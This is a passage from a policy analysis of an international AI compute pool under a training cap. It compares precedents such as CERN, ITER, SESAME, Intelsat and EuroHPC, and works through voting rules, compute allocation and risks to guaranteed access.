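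The project has gone better under the new plan. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine main modules almost six months ahead of schedule. They installed the seventh in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two are due by mid-2027.

Under the ITER agreement, the organisation must obey French law on safety and licensing despite its immunities, which is why a French regulator could stop work on the reactor. The host state of a shared data centre could similarly delay it over power supply or planning permission. The agreement also lets members refuse to transfer equipment or technology if doing so would breach their own export controls. If a compute treaty copied that clause, the United States could join the pool and still block the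 delivery of American chips to it.

### SESAME

Those institutions depend mostly on rich countries. SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, is an exception. Fast electrons circling in its ring give off intense X-rays, which researchers use to study materials, proteins and archaeological objects. Its members include Israel, Iran, the Palestinian Authority, Egypt, Pakistan and Türkiye, several of which have no diplomatic relations with one another. They set it up under UNESCO's auspices, modelled it on CERN, and opened it in 2017.

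SESAME shows that poorer and mutually hostile states can run a shared machine with a lot of outside help. Germany donated parts of a synchrotron that had closed in 1999, and the European Union paid for a solar plant when electricity was at risk of becoming too expensive. Banking sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its dues. A compute pool among similar countries would probably face the same difficulties with power and payments, and unlike SESAME, it could not start with 18-year-old equipment.

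### How chips differ from accelerators

Accelerators last a long time. The proton synchrotron described in CERN's Convention started up in 1959 and still feeds beams to newer machines. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, a pool that began with 1% of it and bought nothing more would have about 0.06% after three years.

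A cap would make this less serious. If states froze the world's stock of compute, the pool's share would hold steady until its chips wore out. Under a per-run cap, the pool could still train the largest legal model, however many chips others had. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and eventually fail, so the pool would need money for replacements, but it wouldn't have to keep up with the frontier.

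AI chips also have many more uses than CERN's accelerators, which are useful mainly for particle physics. A government that seized a cluster of chips could immediately use it for weapons research or surveillance, or sell the chips. A compute pool would therefore have to check what its users were doing, whereas CERN can keep its rule against military work without much effort. The terms for closing the facility would matter more too. ITER's reactor will pass to France as a radioactive structure that has to be dismantled, but a hall full of working chips would be valuable to the host state. CERN's rule, which divides any surplus among the members in proportion to what they have paid, would be safer for a compute pool.

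Unlike the Large Hadron Collider, a compute pool would also have commercial rivals, since anyone with a credit card can rent an H100 for around $2 an hour. If the pool charged its members more than that, finance ministries would ask why their countries belonged to it. Members would still have a good reason to belong if a cap, an export ban or a political quarrel could cut them off from commercial clouds.

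CERN's physicists also have less to divide, because thousands of them can analyse the same collisions without leaving less data for others. An hour on a chip, by contrast, goes to only one job. SESAME and EMBL, which have to divide time on their instruments among users, are therefore better models than CERN for allocating computing time, though CERN gets nearly all the attention.

A compute pool would have some advantages over these facilities. Chatham House points out that processors and servers are modular, so a data centre can grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did. A pool could open with its first thousand chips and add more later, whereas ITER's tokamak can't operate until all nine of its modules are in place. Contributions in kind would also carry less risk than at ITER. One member could supply a complete cluster and another could supply electricity, and if one cluster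 were delayed, users could still work on the rest. But the pool would need to own the donated chips, or at least hold a long lease on them, so that donors couldn't take them back.

### What a compute pool could copy

Dues based on income, like CERN's, would transfer easily to a compute pool. Suppose a pool spent $1 billion a year, split the cost by CERN's percentages and gave each member computing time in proportion to its dues. Estonia would pay $1.7 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 96 H100s all year, enough for three training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

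Pooling would let Estonia finish each run sooner, but it would get no more computing than it had paid for. Income-based dues help a poor country only if its access does not depend on its payments. CERN and EMBL don't allocate research time in proportion to dues. Their open calls, in which anyone eligible can apply and experts judge the proposals, could work for AI research too. But open calls favour experienced teams, so they would not guarantee access to a country with few AI specialists.

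CERN, EMBL and ITER all have legal immunities in their host states. Similar immunities would be worth giving to a compute pool, because they could stop the host from searching its computers or seizing its chips. Under a cap, the treaty would also need to give inspectors access while keeping out the host's police and intelligence services.

Full openness would be harder for a compute pool to maintain. If the pool published a method for training equally good models with half the compute, anyone could use it to get around the cap. The pool might also have to hold confidential data, such as medical records or a company's designs. ITER has a more cautious rule. It allows a reasonable delay before publication so that members can protect their inventions, and it requires them to license those inventions to one another on equal terms. A pool could adopt a similar rule and withhold the few results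 that would endanger the agreement.

Slow purchasing would be a worse problem for chips than for magnets. Nearly five years passed between the first public proposal for CERN, in December 1949, and the Convention's entry into force. At recent rates, the world's stock of AI compute would grow nearly 80-fold in that time. Founders who agreed on a number of chips at the outset would end up with a tiny facility, so they should agree on a budget or a share of the world's stock and let the managers buy what is best when the money arrives.

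### Whether to build on CERN

Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" think it should not be organised like CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), the blueprint for the Centre for Future Generations' European plan, recommends following ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Programme directors there get money, a deadline and wide freedom to choose partners. Petropoulos and colleagues would give directors similar freedom after a three-month test of their plans, and would be satisfied if only about 10% of programmes met their goals. They warn that the institution will fail if ordinary European procurement and hiring rules constrain it.

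They would also drop CERN's openness when the work is dangerous. Partner institutions across Europe would run most of the less sensitive programmes, while in-house teams at a secure central site would handle research that could help attackers. Outside partners' access would depend on how much the members trusted them. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership that already exists in EU law, as the legal basis instead of a new treaty organisation.

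This design makes sense for a laboratory that has to produce breakthroughs, but it suits a guarantee of access much less well. A director who is free to back the boldest idea is also free to turn down the same small country every year, and a body created under EU law would be an odd choice to guarantee access for Kenya or Bangladesh. Petropoulos and colleagues would also reserve at least a quarter of the compute and staff budget for fundamental research, because they expect work with quicker rewards to crowd it out. A pool could reserve a share for its poorest members in the same way.

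CERN, EMBL, the astronomy organisation ESO and the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) take the opposite view in *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), arguing that their governance and expertise are a solid foundation for shared European AI. They propose a research council to set the direction and a small number of centres, some of them inside existing organisations. They would also help allocate computing time fairly, and they want part of the capacity in Europe's planned AI data centres reserved for science. They have an interest in the plan, since some of the new centres would be theirs. But they also have decades of experience choosing among scientists from many countries, which a new institution would take years to acquire.

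Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to six features, including a binding treaty, long-term public money, independence from industry and any single government, and concentration in one place. They argue that the European Commission has used CERN's name for projects that have none of these features. They are probably right that a treaty matters, because it is the part of CERN that most resembles a guarantee of access. Their case for a single site is weaker for compute, because EMBL has done well with several sites and users can reach a distant data centre over the internet.

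The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a treaty can set what each member is owed and still let managers buy chips as they see fit. States that had agreed to negotiate a cap would already be writing a treaty, and could settle the pool's budget, ownership and host duties in the same text. This weakens the usual objection that a treaty takes years.

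## Who should vote, and with how much weight?

A treaty that fixes a pool's budget, ownership and host duties must also specify who can change them later. Under one state, one vote, Kenya's vote would count as much as the United States'. Contribution-weighted voting gives each member votes in proportion to what it pays or invests. A double majority requires most of the members and, counted separately, members who pay most of the money. Existing institutions use all three rules, but nobody has tried any of them on a compute pool, so the arguments for each rely on evidence from those institutions and on arithmetic.

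### Counting heads at CERN

Germany pays a fifth of CERN's dues and Estonia almost nothing, yet each has one of the 25 votes in its Council. Under the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), most decisions need more than half of the members voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. Appointing the Director-General or changing the scale of dues takes two-thirds of all members, which is 17, and admitting a new member takes all 25. A member that owes more than two years of dues loses its vote, although the others can restore it under CERN's Convention if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

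Under these rules alone, members with small economies could vote for spending that Germany and a few others would mostly have to pay for. CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the Council, therefore takes into account how much members pay as well as how many vote in favor. CERN's stated reason, in an undated draft resolution, is that financial decisions should have enough support among those who pay. Under the committee's current terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a budget recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Those supporters must also pay at least 70% of the dues of the members present and 51% of all members' dues. With every member present, Germany could not block a budget recommendation alone, but it could with one or two other large payers. Contract awards need only a majority of members.

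This gives large payers less than a veto. If the committee twice declines to recommend a proposal, the Council may still vote on it, with one vote per member. The committee stage gives large payers time to bargain, which seems to have been enough among European states that broadly want the same thing from CERN. It might not be enough in a pool that included the United States, China and Barbados.

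A rule from CERN would hurt poorer members of a pool. Under it, a member that gets a discount on its dues also loses weight in the vote weighted by contributions, so a country with heavily discounted dues would depend almost entirely on the count that gives each member one vote for its influence.

### Counting money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives most of its votes to members with large economies and divides about 5% of them equally. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, lists the IMF's voting thresholds in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models. Investment decisions need 70% of votes, while amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85%. The United States has more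 than 15% of the votes, so it is the only country that can block amendments and quota changes by itself. Small members jointly elect a director, who casts all of their votes.

ITER's seven members must all agree on the budget, the Director-General, new members and changes to cost sharing. On other matters they seek consensus and, if that fails, vote with weights that reflect their contributions, according to treaty text in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. Europe has 45.6% and the other six have 9.1% each. Europe, as host, must also consent to decisions on safety and licensing.

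*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) governs EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. As adopted, it gave the EU half of the votes, to be cast as one block, and the participating states the other half. This let the EU block anything that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass anything without the support of at least one state.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for a leading power sharing control of a valuable technology. The United States could have built the network alone but wanted the prestige of a shared one during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how interim agreements from 1964 tied votes to expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The formula counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii,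 and the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share could never fall below 50.5%.

But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock on the budget, contracts, launches or the choice of satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three could supply, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

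The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the final agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40%. Treaty changes needed either a double majority (two-thirds of the states, together holding two-thirds of the investment) or the support of 85% of the states, regardless of investment. The board could also pass an important decision if all but three governors backed it, however much those three had invested. A compute pool could use similar rules to give its largest funders a strong voice without letting one of them block everyone else.

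The United States might not accept the same timetable for AI. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but the American share of AI compute is growing. American negotiators might therefore see little reason to give up future control in exchange for a quick agreement.

### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two members can pass it, so the one with 2 votes has as much influence as the others.

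The Banzhaf index measures this. For each member, it counts the winning combinations of yes votes that would lose without that member's vote, which is then called decisive. A member's index is its share of all decisive votes. In the example, each member is decisive twice, so each has a third of the power. The political scientist Lockwood Payton mentions that researchers have long used such indices to study international organisations.

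Large members can also have more power than their share of the votes. If ITER's Council decided by a simple majority of weighted votes, Europe would be decisive in 62 of the 64 ways the other six members could vote, while each of the others would be decisive in only 2. By this measure, Europe would have about 84% of the power with 45.6% of the votes. The actual threshold is set in the Council's rules of procedure, which ITER's members must adopt unanimously.

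The index treats every combination as equally likely. Real governments have allies and rivals, so it describes the rule rather than the politics.

### A test with "Intelsat for AGI"

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an organisation with a voting system like Intelsat's. It would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and its members would stop training frontier models outside it. Building AGI is a different job from sharing compute, but the plan is a good test case because it gives exact vote shares, which few other proposals do. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

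Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

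An ordinary country would have a very small share. If all 184 other UN members were in good standing, the half divided equally would give each of them 0.027%. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get another 0.038% from the half divided by population. Its total of 0.065% is one eight-hundredth of the American share. Kenya's share may not carry votes, because the draft treaty ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The calculations below assume that such shares do carry votes.

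Kenya would also have no seat on the board, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If countries bought all the shares on offer, at most 22 could have more than 1% each. With the nine founders, that makes at most 31 seats, and over 160 countries would have none. Some founders might not have a seat either. For example, New Zealand would get about 0.2% if the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies. By contrast, under a 2021 draft of EuroHPC's statutes from the Council of the EU, each participating state appoints a representative to the Governing Board.

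Most decisions under the plan require a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds. The United States could block these but would need nearly 15 points from other countries to pass one. This arrangement is deliberate, since Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

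To see who would have that influence, suppose that 20 countries buy all the shares for sale and 164 hold only free shares. Suppose also that each group votes as a block. Six combinations reach two-thirds:

- the United States and the other founders (67%)
- the United States and the buyers (75%)
- either of these pairs with the free shareholders (77% or 85%)
- the United States, the other founders and the buyers (90%)
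- everyone (100%).

The United States is decisive in all six winning coalitions. The other founders are decisive in two, as are the buyers, even though the buyers have 50% more votes than the other founders. The 164 countries with free shares have 10% of the votes but are never decisive, even if they all vote together.

The table gives the same four groups under other rules. "States" means a majority of the 193 countries, with one vote each.

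| Rule | United States | Other 8 founders | 20 buyers | 164 free shareholders | Combinations that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of equity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Two-thirds of equity | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 6 |
| Two-thirds of equity and of founders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| One state, one vote | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| States and a majority of equity | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 4 |
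| States and two-thirds of equity | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 3 |

Some of these zeros depend on a narrow margin. The United States and the other founders together have 67% of the vote against a threshold of 66.7%, so if one average founder voted differently, the rest would need a few votes from other members. A few populous countries with free shares might then matter a good deal, but they could not count on that, and the smallest states would rarely matter.

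The rule in the third row comes from MacAskill's main text, which requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' condition, which could let the United States make every major decision alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, their shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points of equity, or 67.5% of the vote. The same would be true before anyone had bought the shares on offer. The drafters could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, or by restoring the founders' condition.

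### Who would refuse to join or to pay

Giving each state one vote would almost certainly drive away the United States, which would pay more than half of the cost but hold only half of one per cent of the votes. Together, 97 countries that had invested nothing could set the budget. The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get the weighted votes it wanted. When it planned Intelsat, it kept the talks away from the UN partly because it expected developing countries to favour equal votes.

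Germany has helped fund CERN for decades with one vote among many, but the funders of a compute pool may be less willing to accept equal votes. CERN's members are fairly similar and use the accelerators for the same kind of research. A pool's funders would know that most members had joined to receive computing time rather than to provide it.

Weighted votes would instead repel the countries with little voting power. A poor state might still join "Intelsat for AGI", because its shares would be free and might bring it some profits, but it would be much less willing to give up its own clusters in exchange. Under the draft treaty, the founders could decide by two-thirds of the votes that a country was no longer in good standing, and the country would lose its free shares and be cut out of AI-related trade. MacAskill concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population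 but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States. That defence makes sense if the alternative is an American monopoly, but it is weaker for a pool under a cap, because the cap would need the cooperation of the countries that the voting rule leaves powerless.

China would have an even better reason to refuse. It could buy the entire 23% and, with its free shares, would still have only about 24%, well short of the third it would need to block a major decision. A cap on AI training can't work without China, so a pool attached to such a cap could hardly use this division of shares. If the United States and China each held 35% instead, each would have a veto under a two-thirds rule. But together they would have 70% and could pass any decision without the rest of the world.

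A double majority prevents this by making them find other states to agree. But if the rule requires a majority of states and only a simple majority of equity, the American block and the 164 free shareholders would have all the power in the test. The other founders and the buyers would own 38% of the equity and decide nothing, so they might well stop paying and apply for free shares. Raising the equity threshold to two-thirds gives every group some power, but only 3 of the 16 combinations of groups could then pass a proposal, so the pool would often have to keep its existing rules.

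Some institutions balance the two sides as groups. The World Bank's investment guarantee agency gives rich countries, as a group, the same number of votes as developing countries. The Seabed Authority's council has separate chambers for interests such as investors and developing states, and important decisions need two-thirds of all members and a majority in each chamber. These rules protect minorities without requiring each country to trust a formula, but the Seabed Authority shows that they may not satisfy the United States.

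Funders argue, with good reason, that nobody will pay for something they can't control. This argument is strongest for spending, because funders would bear the cost of other members' extravagance, and weaker for access. Germany, for example, helps control CERN's budget but can't decide which Estonian physicists may use the results. Recipients argue, just as reasonably, that a guarantee of access is worthless if funders can vote it away. The two arguments conflict only if the same voting rule covers both spending and access.

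Even a good voting rule won't help if the losing side can ignore it. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and give all founders access to switches that could shut down its data centres. The switches would deter an American takeover of a dangerous project, but they wouldn't help a small country whose access a host state had cut off, because that country would need the computers to keep running.

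### The two-member council

The draft cap by Scher and colleagues gives formal control to the United States and China. Their Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that oversees monitoring. Both states would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could add members to the council later, or invite other states to join its discussions without a vote.

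Scher and colleagues want a small council because an agreement can respond faster when fewer states must consent to changes. They also think the council should reflect who has the power to make a cap succeed or fail. Only council members would pay the regular budget, so other states could not complain of paying without a vote, though they would still have to obey the council's decisions.

The argument for speed holds when the two powers agree, but if they disagree, a council of two can deadlock just as a council of 193 can. The draft allows for this by letting the head of the technical body tighten or otherwise change the training limits for 30 days if inaction would be a security risk. The council must approve any extension.

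Kenya could win every vote in a pool and still not get to train its model, because the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance. No voting rule inside the pool could override a refusal. The treaty would have to limit the grounds for refusal or provide an appeal, and the pool's members would need to negotiate this before they gave up their own chips.

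### Which decisions need which rule

Posner and Sykes conclude in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, because it is hard to design a rule that lets members decide efficiently and also protects their legitimate interests. A pool can make the problem easier by using different rules for different decisions, as CERN and ITER do.

Funders need the most protection on the budget. Requiring approval from a majority of members, and from members who together provide two-thirds of contributions, would stop recipients from spending funders' money without their agreement. It would also stop the largest funders from shrinking the pool alone. ITER's unanimity rule is workable because it has only seven members, and it would be unworkable with a hundred. If members can't agree on a new budget, the treaty should let the previous year's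 continue, so that a group able to block a budget can't use that power to close the facility.

Admission should probably not depend on an ordinary vote. CERN and ITER require unanimity, which suits organizations that are free to choose their members. But if access is a reward for accepting a cap, unanimity would let a single member keep out a rival that had met every obligation. The treaty could instead list the conditions for joining and admit any state that met them. "Intelsat for AGI" comes close to this by treating the exclusion of a willing applicant that accepts the rules as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes.

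Setting safety limits requires speed and technical judgement more than representation. The body that runs the cap would set the limits for everyone, and the pool's members could add stricter rules for their own machines but not looser ones. A group of rich members could abuse this power to free up chips by calling a poor country's project unsafe. The pool could adopt the 30-day limit from the draft by Scher and colleagues, so that an emergency restriction would lapse unless a double majority confirmed it.

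The pool can't wait for a vote before suspending a user. CERN gives 21 days' notice of an ordinary Council session and ten days' notice of an extraordinary one, though its President can waive the ten days in an extreme emergency. In 21 days, 1,000 H100s could do nearly twice as many operations as the draft cap allows for a single model. The pool's staff would therefore need the power to stop a job at once. They should have to give reasons, and the suspension should end after a few weeks unless an independent panel or the members extend it.

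Suspending a whole country is much more serious, and here the recipients need protection. It should require two-thirds of the equity and two-thirds of the states, and the country concerned should not vote. If the equity vote alone were enough, the United States and its fellow founders could cut off any of the 164 countries in the test. If the vote of states alone were enough, those countries could suspend the United States and keep using the chips it had paid for. Amending the suspension rule should require the same majorities or higher ones. Otherwise a group without the votes to suspend a country could change the rule and then suspend the country.

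## Who would get computing time, and what would make it a guarantee?

A member with a fair vote could still get very little computing time. A pool could give every state an equal share, give each state time in proportion to what it pays, let experts choose the best projects, or guarantee every state a minimum and award the rest on merit. Public supercomputing programmes in Europe and the United States provide good evidence about allocating time by payment and by merit. Nobody has tested a guarantee of computing time against a hostile host or a supplier that refuses to deliver, so the evidence on how a guarantee would hold up in those cases comes from nuclear fuel and vaccines.

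### Equal shares

If a pool of 10,000 H100s were divided equally among 100 member states, each state would get 100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100 chips do about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is enough for three training runs at the 10^24-operation ceiling in their draft treaty, if the state uses its chips for nothing else.

In practice it would get less. Chips break down, 16-bit training takes twice as long, and researchers usually make many small trial runs before they attempt a large one. One or two large models a year is probably more realistic.

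That is still a lot of computing for most countries. Each of the 100 states would get roughly as much in a year as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted for all the early projects of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers free computing time. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimates that NAIRR had allocated about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in total at an early stage. The true figure was higher, because CSET left out some hours that were not tied to a particular machine.

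A state could spread its share over the year or take it all at once. If it used 100 chips all year, each large run would take 116 days. If it booked all 10,000 chips for 1% of the year, it would have them for just over three and a half days and could finish a run in about 28 hours. Most states would probably want a few chips always available for experiments and a large block for the final run.

Equal shares are easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but they ignore population, so Tuvalu would get as much as India. Members could divide part of the time by population, as MacAskill does with the free shares in his plan, though a few very populous countries would then get most of that part.

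### Buying a share: the Czech Republic and LUMI-AI

The European partnership EuroHPC has ordered a supercomputer, LUMI-AI, for a site in Finland. The contract is worth 387.8 million euros (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). EuroHPC will own the machine, and a consortium of Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will run it. It should start operating in the second half of 2027 (Týden.cz, 2026, *Čeští vědci a firmy budou mít přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších AI*).

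The Czech government is paying 7.37 million euros towards the purchase, according to *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026), an announcement from IT4Innovations, the country's national supercomputing centre. That is 1.9% of the contract. If each country's share of computing time matches its share of the funding, the Czechs will get the equivalent of the whole machine for about a week each year.

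EuroHPC's share of computing time will match its share of the funding at KarolAIna, a smaller AI supercomputer planned for the Czech Republic. EuroHPC will pay for half of the 40-million-euro project that includes the machine and use half of the machine's capacity, according to CIIRC CTU's *Czech Republic secures its own Artificial Intelligence Factory*.

A country that buys a share of a pooled machine can decide for itself which of its projects use that share, as the Czech Republic does with the LUMI supercomputer. According to IT4Innovations' *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*, the Czech share is more than 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 250 chips running constantly. IT4Innovations awards the time in national competitions three times a year, so no foreign panel can turn down every Czech project.

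This is a good deal for a middle-sized rich country. For 7.37 million euros it could have bought about 240 H100s at the 2025 price, but it would also have needed a building, a power supply and engineers, and it could never have used the chips as part of a much larger system.

Poor countries would be worse off if every state had to pay for its own share, but the sums are small. At $2 an hour for each H100, 100 chips cost $1.75 million a year. Donors could buy equal shares for the 80 poorest members for $140 million a year, so the $1 billion that Guterres suggests as a minimum for his Global Fund for AI would cover about seven years.

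Funders might resent members who take computing time without paying for it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. Ostrom held that the rules for taking should match the rules for contributing, and Garrido-Merchán infers that a commons is unstable if members can take without contributing. Under a cap, though, a state that agrees not to build its own large clusters has contributed something, even if it pays nothing. The treaty should probably count that restraint as a contribution, or funders will come to see the poorer members' share as charity that they can reduce.

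### Merit review

EuroHPC awards time from its own share through open calls. In a presentation, Wood (2025) counted 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects since the first machines opened in 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one server, often with several chips. Two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes have no GPUs, so these totals include much ordinary scientific computing.

Users do get time on machines in other countries through the calls. EuroHPC allocates 35% of the computing time on Karolina, an older Czech machine, and two Karolina users won prizes in 2025 for work done partly on it, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*. One worked for a German fusion company and the other for a Turkish company that makes AI tools for lawyers.

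NAIRR allocates computing time by merit review, with no regional shares. Since January 2024 it has served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection process. Applicants write up to three pages, and at least two reviewers read each proposal in a monthly round. A committee with members from every computing provider then matches successful projects to machines and may change the amount of computing time they receive. If a good project needs more than its chosen machine can spare, the organisers move it to others that can meet the need as far as possible, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

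Both programmes have added faster routes for small requests. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a listing of funding calls, gives the waiting times for EuroHPC's AI routes. The dates of EuroHPC's science call come from EuroHPC JU (2025), the partnership's legal body.

| Route | Size of request | Advertised wait |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | Entry level | 2 working days, first come, first served |
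| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | No fixed deadlines |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 10 working days, with deadlines about twice a month |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Depends on the project | Six deadlines in 2026 |
| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped, for up to 3 months | 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research request | Depends on the project | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks to set up |

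A run at the 10^24 ceiling takes about 280,000 H100-hours, more than five times the Fast Lane limit. Most users would want far less than that, so the pool could approve most requests within days and keep full review for the largest.

*FAIR-Compute*, a study of shared research computing published in July 2026, concludes that manual peer review limits the growth of shared facilities more than hardware does. In interviews for the study, facility operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. A pool with applicants from 100 states would also have to find reviewers who understood farming in Malawi or speech recognition in Quechua.

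### States with few applicants

Merit review favours people who have used large computers before. NAIRR's reviewers consider a team's experience and expect the team to justify the hours it requests. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) contrast good and bad requests in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. In a good one, the team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, based on its own finding that one training run took about 500 hours on an older chip. In a bad one, the applicants ask for 18,000 hours on servers with four GPUs each (72,000 GPU-hours), after describing earlier experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000. The reviewers can't tell how the applicants got from one number to the other.

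The reviewers are right to be strict, because a badly planned project wastes computing time. But a team that has never had access to chips has no earlier run times to report. NAIRR's Start-Up route is meant for such teams and gives them a small amount of computing time to test their programs before they write a full request.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) asks whether shared resources in the United States will reach researchers at poorer institutions and whether those researchers know how to use them. The gap between Stanford and the national university of a very poor country is much wider than the gap between Stanford and a small American college.

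The pool of 10,000 H100s can do about 315 runs a year, each of 10^24 operations. Suppose that every proposal asks for one full run, and that 20 members with strong research communities submit 40 proposals each while the other 80 submit one each. Those 20 members would then submit 800 of the 880 proposals for 315 places.

| Rule | Average runs for each of the 20 strong states | Average runs for each of the other 80 |
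|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Merit, with the same success rate for all | 14 | 0.4 |
| Merit, with newcomers half as likely to succeed | 15 | 0.2 |
| Half in equal shares, half on merit with the same success rate | 8.8 | 1.8 |

In the second row, about 51 states get nothing that year, even though the reviewers treat every proposal alike. If newcomers are half as likely to succeed, about 65 states get nothing. Most of the inequality therefore comes from the number of applications, and unbiased reviewers could not remove it.

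These numbers are invented, but they show why merit review alone cannot compensate a state for accepting a cap. Every state that joins gives up the right to build large clusters, including those with no one to write a good proposal this year.

Merit review should still play a large part in dividing the time. If the pool divided all its time equally, a state with hundreds of capable researchers would get no more than one with three. Under the mixed rule in the last row, every state can count on one large run a year with some time left for experiments, and the strong states still get almost five times as much as the others. This rule seems the fairest of the four, and the strong states would accept it more readily than equal shares. The minimum should come with preparation time and engineers who can help new teams use it.

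Politicians could still interfere with the part awarded on merit. In November 2026, EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the participating states have seats, approved the proposals selected in the latest call for its largest allocations, according to EuroHPC JU's published list of decisions. This may be harmless among European partners, but in a pool that includes rivals, the expert panel should have the last word on individual projects, and the board should set only the budget and the criteria.

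### Unused time

Unused chip time cannot be saved for later, and equal shares would leave many hours unused. If 60 of the 100 states used only a quarter of their time, the pool would lose the equivalent of 142 large runs a year.

Shared systems often have a lot of idle capacity. Research institutions share more than 1,400 GPUs through the National Research Platform, an American network. Average use of its GPUs rose from about 21% to 31% after the operators introduced reservations for one popular type of chip, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025). The network includes many older chips, which are probably in less demand.

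Its operators fill some of the gaps on the network with low-priority jobs that they can interrupt as soon as a higher-priority user needs the machine. A pool could do this too. Training programs can save their progress regularly, so they need not lose much work when interrupted.

The pool should also make states confirm their bookings. Each state could have a right to a minimum amount of computing time every quarter but have to say a few weeks ahead how much it would use. Any guaranteed time it didn't plan to use would go to projects that had narrowly missed an award. The state would keep its full right in the next quarter, so that a country that was slow to train its first researchers wouldn't permanently lose the time it needed once they were ready.

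Letting states save hours for later is harder, because if 60 states saved most of their time until December and then all asked for it, the pool could not serve them. Letting each state save a small amount, perhaps one quarter's worth, would allow it to prepare a large run without overloading the pool.

Some governments might prefer to sell their computing time. A poor country could get up to $1.75 million a year for its 100 chips at market prices, and might reasonably decide that it needed nurses more than computing time. But if many states sold, the pool would become another cloud service for rich users. Members could allow governments to sell three months' time but forbid permanent sales, so that no government could sell its successors' access.

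### What could break the guarantee

All these rules depend on the pool continuing to work and staying open to its members. The table lists the most likely failures and the remedies a treaty could provide.

| Failure | Remedy | What the remedy can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The host state seizes the site or blocks access | Legal immunities and sites in several states | A host that is willing to break the treaty can still cut the power |
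| Chip exporters refuse to supply replacements | A duty to license them, and more than one supplier | Very few countries can make advanced chips |
| Funders stop paying | Money paid in advance | The reserve eventually runs out |
| A majority suspends a user for political reasons | Written criteria and quick arbitration | The majority may ignore the ruling |
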